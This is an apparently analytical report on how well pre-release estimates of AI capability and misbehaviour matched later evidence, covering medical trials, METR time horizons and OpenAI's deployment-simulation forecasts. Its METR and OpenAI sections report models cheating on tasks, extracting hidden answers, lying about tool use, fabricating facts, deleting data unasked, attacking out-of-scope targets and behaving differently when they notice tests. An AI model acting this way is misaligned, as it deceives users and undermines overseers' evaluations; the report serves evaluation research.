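Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 working alone had a median of 92%, well above that of the doctors who used it, and after statistical adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI.

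To get the model's own score, the researchers used GPT-4 more skilfully than the doctors did. They had refined their prompt over several rounds and gave GPT-4 the case along with the questions, while the doctors had to think of their own prompts. Eight of the 50 doctors had never used ChatGPT before. The model's score is also imprecise because it comes from three runs, and its 16-point advantage could plausibly be anything from 2 to 30 points. Other doctors had already examined the patients, chosen what to report and written it up, so the 92% is an estimate of how well GPT-4 reasons about a well-prepared case, not how well it would diagnose a patient who walks in.

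### The same cases with a redesigned workflow

About a year later, some of the same researchers tried to close the gap by changing how doctors used the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors the same six cases and marked their answers on the same scale. They set up a version of GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise both. At the start of each session, a researcher showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case.

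In one group, the doctors saw the model's opinion before giving their own. In the other, they first answered using their usual sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and could revise their answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual sources | 75% |
| Doctors who gave their own answer first, then saw the model's | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's answer first | 85% |
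| The model alone | 87% |

The study had no separate control group. The 75% is the average of the second group's first answers, so the rise to 82% compares the same doctors before and after a second look, and some might have improved just by thinking again. They also knew they would get to revise their answers, which may have made them less careful at first. But 75% is almost the same as the 74% in the earlier trial, where the control group had no second chance. The comparison between 75% and 85% is stronger because it involves two different groups of doctors, and sessions were randomly assigned to each method.

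The model itself doesn't seem to have caused the doctors' improvement. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 between the two trials, but working alone it had a median score of 92% in the first and 89.5% in the second. The instructions, the order of work and the doctors' experience with AI did change. In the first trial, 16% of the doctors used AI at least weekly, compared with 39% in the second. Everett and colleagues can't separate the effect of the new workflow from that of practice.

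If better instructions and more practice can recover most of the lost benefit for doctors, they might also recover some of it for beginners in biology, like those in the laboratory trial, even if the models stop improving. Beginners would probably gain less, because they are less likely than doctors to recognise a bad suggestion.

Doctors who answered first and then saw the model's opinion improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but made them worse in 12. The doctors' answers also influenced the model, even though it had been instructed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, compared with 3% when it wasn't. This may be why showing the model's answer first led to better final diagnoses and next steps, since a second opinion that copies the first is less likely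 to catch an error.

Medical research has been slow to test newer models in this way. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, which Goh and colleagues ran with GPT-4 in late 2023. The review excluded preprints, such as Everett and colleagues' report of their trial, and a single author chose the studies, so it may have missed others.

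Sánchez found better results for AI that examines images. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found growths that might become cancerous in 54.8% of patients with AI, compared with 40.4% without it. Unlike chatbots, these specialised systems examine every image routinely, so the benefit doesn't depend on a doctor deciding what to ask.

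## METR's time horizons: the same models measured twice

METR's results allow a much closer comparison of early and later estimates than the biology and medical trials do, because METR has measured several models twice on the same scale and published a margin of error each time. METR had not yet introduced that scale when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024.

### A test of o1-preview that set no upper limit

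METR had about ten days, from late August to early September 2024, to test OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, before their release. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes the results. In a basic scaffold, the models planned well and wrote good code in a single step, but they used tools poorly and responded badly to feedback. In an improved scaffold, where they advised other agents, they did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time.

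METR reported that the new models did not outperform the best public model, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The models reasoned well, a little work on the scaffold had improved their results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR defined "fixable" broadly, and expected that many of these failures would need more than a small change to the scaffold. The result was still only a lower bound, and METR presented it as one.

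### How METR computes a time horizon

In March 2025 METR introduced a measure that puts weak and strong models on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

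METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. If METR has no usable human time, a researcher or expert estimates one.

The model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

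chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

The fit chooses the two unknowns, h and β, that best match the model's results. When a task's length equals h, the chance of success is exactly half, so h is the time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply the curve falls. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. With a factor of five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a two-hour horizon has these chances:

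| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

To get a margin of error, Kwa and colleagues recalculated the horizon 10,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts, and took the range that held 95% of the results.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually finishes much faster, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found similar consistency, with 83% of the sets of repeated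 attempts being all passes or all failures. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a two-hour task for a contractor might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The work is also marked by a program, and METR's study of maintainers showed that this kind of marking accepts work that a project would reject.

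### GPT-5 at launch

METR tested GPT-5 before its release and estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's log dates the figure to 6 August 2025, the day before launch. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the testers used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

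METR concluded that models like GPT-5, even with some further development, were unlikely to pose a danger by automating AI research or by copying themselves and escaping control. In November 2025, METR also judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, to be a low-risk improvement.

### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15, changed the description or human time of another 53, and left 102 unchanged. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before and listed the old and new values for seven of them. The brackets give the 95% intervals.

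| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 [44–144] | 101 [58–170] | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] | −57% |
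| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] | −35% |

Only some of the old values were pre-release estimates. METR measured GPT-5 before its release and almost certainly did the same with o3, because it logged o3's value on the day OpenAI released the model and says a measurement takes at least a week or two. It measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 after their release, and both GPT-4 versions were more than a year old when METR introduced the method.

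If the new values are right, METR's early estimates were too low by 76 minutes for GPT-5 and 27 minutes for o3. But two upward revisions are weak evidence that pre-release tests tend to underestimate models. The estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 also rose, so early access can't fully explain the increases. The revisions also aren't independent, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and a suite that happens to contain hard ones lowers every model's estimate.

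Six of the seven new values also lie inside the old intervals. The exception is the November version of GPT-4, whose new value of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks. The method's interval for GPT-5 runs from about one hour to nearly five, so a single revision can't reveal a bias of an hour or so.

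GPT-4's large percentage falls may reflect small differences in performance. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, so a few more failures in that range can move a model's 50% point a long way. The 50% points of both versions of GPT-4 were in or close to that range before and after the revision.

### New tasks, new software and chance

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation, with a smaller part from the new software. For o3, it ran all four combinations of tasks and software. These are the horizons in minutes:

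| Tasks | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old suite | 94 | 78 |
| New suite | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon whether METR used the old or the new software. Switching to the new software lowered it on the old tasks and barely changed it on the new ones. The new software can't have caused the fall in the horizon of GPT-4's March 2023 version either, because METR tested that model on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew it.

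Chance can have a large effect on these measurements. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose 34%, from 122 to 164 minutes, when METR changed only the software, yet METR found no statistically significant difference between the model's scores on the two systems. GPT-5 wasn't in the software comparison, so we can't tell how much of its 55% rise came from the software, but some of it could easily be due to chance.

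METR reports the combined effect of repairing its old tasks and adding new ones, but only the repairs strictly correct errors. Most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. If a faulty scorer had rejected good work by GPT-5, fixing it would correct an underestimate. METR also added 73 tasks. It thinks these probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes the quantity it is estimating.

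The revision made progress look faster because it lowered the estimated horizons of the weakest models and raised those of the strongest. For models released since 2023, the estimated time for horizons to double fell from 165 days to 131.

### The March 2026 correction and GPT-5's current value

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, most tasks in the suite are shorter than its horizon, so the data mainly determine the upper part of the curve. A flatter curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon longer. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected most older ones less.

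Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the largest published example, Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists later leaderboard values of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, down from 320, and 100 minutes for Opus 4, down from 101.

GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at launch, 138 in January's list of old values, and 214 on the new suite. A 20% cut, the largest METR reports, would lower the 214 to 171. But GPT-5's horizon was between those of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so its cut was probably between theirs too. That would make its current value about 200 minutes and the launch estimate roughly a third too low, compared with 36% too low if the current value were still 214. In September 2026, METR's FAQ still gave the launch figure of 2 hours 17 minutes.

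The difference probably didn't affect the safety judgement. METR had concluded that models somewhat more capable than GPT-5 would also be low-risk, so its conclusion already allowed for an error of about an hour.

### Too few long tasks for the strongest models

An estimate is most reliable when the suite has many tasks on both sides of the model's horizon. Plenty of tasks were beyond GPT-5's horizon, but few are beyond the horizons of newer models. The suite used from January had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could plausibly take anywhere from three to 48 hours.

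Doubling the number of long tasks helped at first, lowering the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally.

METR's checks on Opus 4.6 show that its time horizon depends heavily on a few results. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. More surprisingly, the horizon also fell, from 12 hours to nine, when METR counted all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks,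 so a few careless mistakes there flatten the curve, which then falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

Most of the alternative methods METR tried gave recent models shorter horizons, by up to 35%. Errors in the task lengths probably make the horizons too long as well. The tasks listed as longest likely include some whose length METR overestimated, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to be listed among the longest. METR's rough correction for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

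An error in the opposite direction makes the measured horizons too short. METR averages only the times of people who finished a task, so hard tasks that some people gave up on look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the rate of progress is much better established than any one model's horizon.

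### What METR does when the suite runs out

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating then made even the measurements below that limit doubtful. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

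| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't treat any of these figures as a robust estimate. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what the model did, but the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours may underestimate what it can do. METR instead used other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

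METR replaced the suite in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

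The models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A single horizon in hours would not show that weakness. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty need not keep rising with human time as it did on the earlier suite, so longer tasks may not fit the old scale. GPT-5's horizon could therefore change again if METR tested the model on the new tasks, even if METR made no mistakes in either measurement.

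## OpenAI's forecasts of model behaviour, checked after release

METR measured GPT-5 a second time because it had enlarged its set of tasks, but the new tasks made the two figures harder to compare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI planned their second measurement from the start. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), they forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and then counted how often the models did. The study measures misbehaviour, such as lying about a web search, rather than capability, but developers could adapt its design to check capability estimates.

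### How OpenAI makes and checks a forecast

OpenAI starts with real conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed. It picks user messages at random, cuts each conversation off after that message, and has the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking grades every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain harassment, the forecast for harassment is 20 per 100,000. OpenAI freezes the forecasts and the grading instructions, and after the release it runs the same grader on the new model's real replies.

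The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the last three models, 60 forecasts in all. Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others cover deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

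Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, because those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were made retrospectively. Williams and colleagues registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, around the time of the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which were not strictly pre-release.

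The same grader labels both the forecast and the outcome, so the two can agree even if the grader misses some kinds of misbehaviour. The conversations exclude business customers, chats with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

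The correlation overstates how accurate the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and a forecast can achieve much of the correlation by putting them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecasts and outcomes, while using GPT-5.2's observed rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

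Predicting which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common was a harder test of the forecasts. OpenAI's usual safety tests cover nine of the harmful-content categories and use difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In those categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts got it right for seven (54%).

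The gap therefore comes from five changes. Three concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the difficult prompts, so the prompts predicted no direction of change. For the other two, the prompts predicted the wrong direction. When small changes are included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20 of 27 changes, and the difficult prompts 16.

Scores on difficult prompts are also hard to convert into expected rates in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues did this by fitting a curve for each category, using only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 didn't fail any of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the curve predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

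### Assuming that nothing would change

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a much simpler method, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The evidence didn't support it. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. They scored each forecast with a standard penalty, for which lower is better:

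penalty = −[k × log(p) + (n − k) × log(1 − p)] ÷ n

Here *n* is the number of real replies sampled, *k* is the number that contained the misbehaviour, and *p* is the forecast rate. The penalty is large when the forecast made the observed count very unlikely, and errors on common kinds of misbehaviour tend to affect the average most. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

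| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts half as often as GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 fabricated them more often. These two results almost cancel out in the average.

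Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It did so in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody can use this distinction before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change. A no-change forecast is also bound to do badly on categories chosen because their rates changed.

The evidence gave more support to a second hypothesis, that the simulation would be more accurate than rates estimated from the difficult prompts. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories, and if the two methods were equally good, an average advantage as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 5% of the time. However, Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

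### The miss on calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.1 was the first model to do this, and Williams and colleagues found that their automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have caught it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. The observed rate was three times that of GPT-5.2, although they had forecast that the problem would nearly disappear.

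To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after release, this time with conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two parts:

forecast ÷ observed = (forecast ÷ rerun) × (rerun ÷ observed)

The first part measures the effect of using conversations from an older model, by comparing two simulations of GPT-5.4 that differ only in the conversations. The second part measures how far the simulation differs from ChatGPT, by comparing simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the older conversations can explain at most that much of the miss on calculator hacking. The simulation has to account for a factor of at least eight.

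Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this, but in the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI still reported a median error of 1.5 times from the simulation alone. OpenAI also reported that the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking, which is only mildly reassuring after the forecast for GPT-5.4.

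The fixes also made it harder to check later forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast, for example, that about 0.056% of replies would contain harassment, and warned that its estimates sometimes had "significant biases". When GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI said it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour. It did report a rougher check on GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation of coding work inside OpenAI had suggested that Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. Monitoring of the real work found an increase of similar size.

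### More forecasts were too low than too high

The headline error, a factor of 1.5, does not show whether forecasts were too high or too low. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 per 100,000 are both off by a factor of 1.5. The direction matters greatly for safety, because a forecast that is too low means the model misbehaves more often than the developer expected.

Williams and colleagues published the numbers needed to work out the signs for 38 of the 60 forecasts. They show the other 22 only as bars in charts.

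| Model | Forecasts with published numbers | Too low | Too high | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| All three | 38 | 24 | 13 | 1 |

If forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would arise about 10% of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence of bias, because it treats the forecasts as independent when they come from the same simulation and mostly repeat the same categories. The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence. Ten of the 38 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all ten were too low. On average, measured as a ratio, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were about a third below the observed rates, or about a fifth below excluding calculator hacking.

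The tendency for forecasts to be too low comes mainly from harmful content. For GPT-5.4, eight of the harmful-content forecasts were too low and two were too high, while in the other nine categories four were too low and five too high. The published numbers for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 cover only harmful content, so the 22 missing forecasts could weaken the overall tendency.

Part of any single forecast error may come from timing. The rates often varied more from week to week within one model's release period than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts a model's instructions after release. The observed rates for GPT-5.4 come from a two-week window that began a week after release.

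### Models that notice they are being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it behaves with users. The forecast of misbehaviour will be too low if the model behaves better because it expects someone to check, and too high if it behaves carelessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In a capability test, the model may underperform on purpose.

Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, simulated ones, and ordinary tests of behaviour and ability:

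| Measure | Real | Simulated | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, classed the record as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned being tested for its behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considered how someone would grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise an ordinary test when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but not that it usually thinks about this while working. On SWE-bench, the second copy classed every record as a test, but the model considered grading or monitoring in its reasoning in only 29% of them. These figures also don't show that noticing a test changed the model's coding score.

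OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Serious flags for misbehaviour fell by 53%, from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness of being tested, the fall was 57%. Openly expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but this check would miss any awareness that the models didn't express.

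Outside testers had more trouble with Astra's awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version and found that Astra expressed this awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour in either direction. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the permitted targets, but it often considered that the setting might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the setting is fake, AISI's results overstate the danger to real projects.

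### What a similar check of capability would need

OpenAI writes that the technique could be used for "any deployment-time model property". That may include delivered performance, but it would have to be graded differently. A grader can often spot a lie about a web search by reading the reply and the model's reasoning, but to find out whether code is good enough to keep, someone has to run and review it, as METR's maintainers did.

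A developer could have the new model complete several hundred real coding requests from start to finish, then ask maintainers which results they would accept. Before release, it would record the share accepted as its final forecast. After release, the maintainers would judge a fresh sample of real jobs by the same standard, without knowing which jobs came from the pre-release simulation.

Williams and colleagues simulated only the next reply to a user, but useful work usually takes many steps. For coding agents, they have another model imitate the tools, with access to the project's files and records of earlier tool use. When GPT-5.4 was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The simulation therefore looks real, but a capability test also needs the tools' answers to be correct. If the imitation reports that broken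 code works, the tested model's score will be too high.

People ask a model for things they think it can do, so conversations with an older model contain few tasks that only the new one could manage. Replaying those conversations would show whether the new model does familiar work better, but would reveal little about its new abilities. The developer would also need to add harder tasks and guess how common they will become.

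An upper limit on a model's capability is harder to check this way, because ordinary users rarely try hard to get the most out of a model and random sampling isn't designed to find the best result. The method also can't measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI presents its capability results only as lower bounds, which a later, higher score can't contradict. To make a forecast that could turn out wrong, OpenAI would have to say how high it expects the score to go. It might predict, for example, that outside testers with six months and 100 million tokens per attempt will get the model to solve between 50% and 65% of a hidden set of tasks. Checking that forecast would require someone to pay the testers.

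For either kind of check, the developer would need to keep the old test software running, or it could lose the comparison, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. It should also publish whether each forecast was too high or too low, and compare its forecasts with the simple guess that the new model will score the same as the old one.

Outsiders can already make rough forecasts of misbehaviour without OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues repeated their method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations, and were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time. But only OpenAI has the records needed to count how often its models misbehaved after release, so outsiders can check their forecasts only if OpenAI publishes the results.

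## What the cases show together, and which cases never get recorded

The table compares the cases. A negative error means the early estimate was too low. Where nobody measured both values on the same scale, the table gives only the direction of the error.

| Early estimate | Later evidence | Signed error | Same model? | Who reported it | Would a threshold decision have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
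| Ceiling on Humanity's Last Exam, six models | Retest with 5 million tokens, up from 64,000 | −12 points | Yes | AISI | None at stake |
| Ceiling of GPT-5 in hacking | Runs in XBOW's scaffold, on other tasks | Negative, size unknown | Yes | XBOW, which sells the scaffold | Probably not |
| Ceiling of Claude in hacking, 2025 | Espionage campaign | Probably negative, size unknown | Unknown | Anthropic | No formal threshold |
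| Ceiling of Mythos Preview on a simulated network | Test of a newer version | −3 completed runs in 10 | No | AISI | No, Anthropic had already withheld it |
| Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits | Two harder tests | None clear | Version unclear | Anthropic | No |
| GPT-5's time horizon | Larger set of tasks, corrected curve | About a third too low | Yes | METR | No |
| o3 on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1 | Tests of the released product | About +15 points on each | No | Epoch AI and ARC Prize | None at stake |
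| Llama 4 Maverick's rank on LMArena | Votes on the downloadable version | 30 places too high | No | LMArena | None at stake |
| Coding tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified | Maintainers' reviews | +24 points | Yes | METR | Unknown |
| Time that AI saves experienced developers | Randomised trial | 43 points too high | Yes | METR | None at stake |
| Novices finishing laboratory tasks with AI | Randomised trial | +22 points | Mostly | Active Site, part-funded by an industry body | No, the safeguards were a precaution |
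| Medical chatbots naming the right condition | Trial with the public | +60 points | Yes | University of Oxford | None at stake |
| GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour | Count of real replies | About a third too low | Yes | OpenAI | Unknown |

Test results lean low in six rows and high in six, and one row shows no clear error. That even split means little, because it depends on how one divides the cases. If o3's two tests each had a row, overestimates would outnumber underestimates.

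### Errors about the ceiling and about delivered performance

The signs of the errors look much less random when the rows are grouped by what people wanted to know. The clear errors about a ceiling were all negative, while those about what customers, patients, programmers or novices would get from a model were all positive. GPT-5's time horizon fits neither group well because it measures performance on a fixed set of tasks, and the last row concerns behaviour, not ability.

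The methods made some of these signs likely from the start. The definition of a ceiling makes negative errors more likely, because later failures don't count against an earlier success. The maintainers' result favours positive errors, because METR assumed that the tests never reject a good change, so the maintainers' reviews could only reduce the number of successes.

The medical and laboratory trials could have shown that expectations were too low or too high. People using a model can do better than the model alone by catching its mistakes and adding what it doesn't know, but in the trial with the public they did far worse. The laboratory forecast could have been too low if novices had learned faster than the specialists expected. These rows are therefore better evidence than the maintainers' reviews that people tend to expect too much, although the laboratory trial had only nine successes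 in total.

The sizes of these errors are hard to compare. The largest measured error is the 60-point one in medicine. The errors about hacking may matter more for safety, but nobody has measured them.

The later evidence would not clearly have reversed any safety decision in the table. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5 comes closest, because the company inferred from low scores that the model was below the High threshold. The lack of clear reversals is mildly reassuring, but developers made several of these decisions as precautions, and a model wrongly rated below a threshold might only draw attention after someone had used it to do harm.

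### Rare successes and the number of users

The table isn't a fair sample of estimates, and one reason is the sheer number of people who use a model after release. Suppose each attempt at something has the same small chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an ability that shows up once in 100,000 attempts, the formula gives:

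| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

If a model succeeds at a task once in 100,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly see no successes, even if the test is run correctly. Once a million users have the model, some of them will almost certainly succeed. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the success rate is below about 0.3%. That is consistent with a rate of one in 100,000, so it doesn't prove that the model can't do the task.

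Real requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general formula, in which each request has its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

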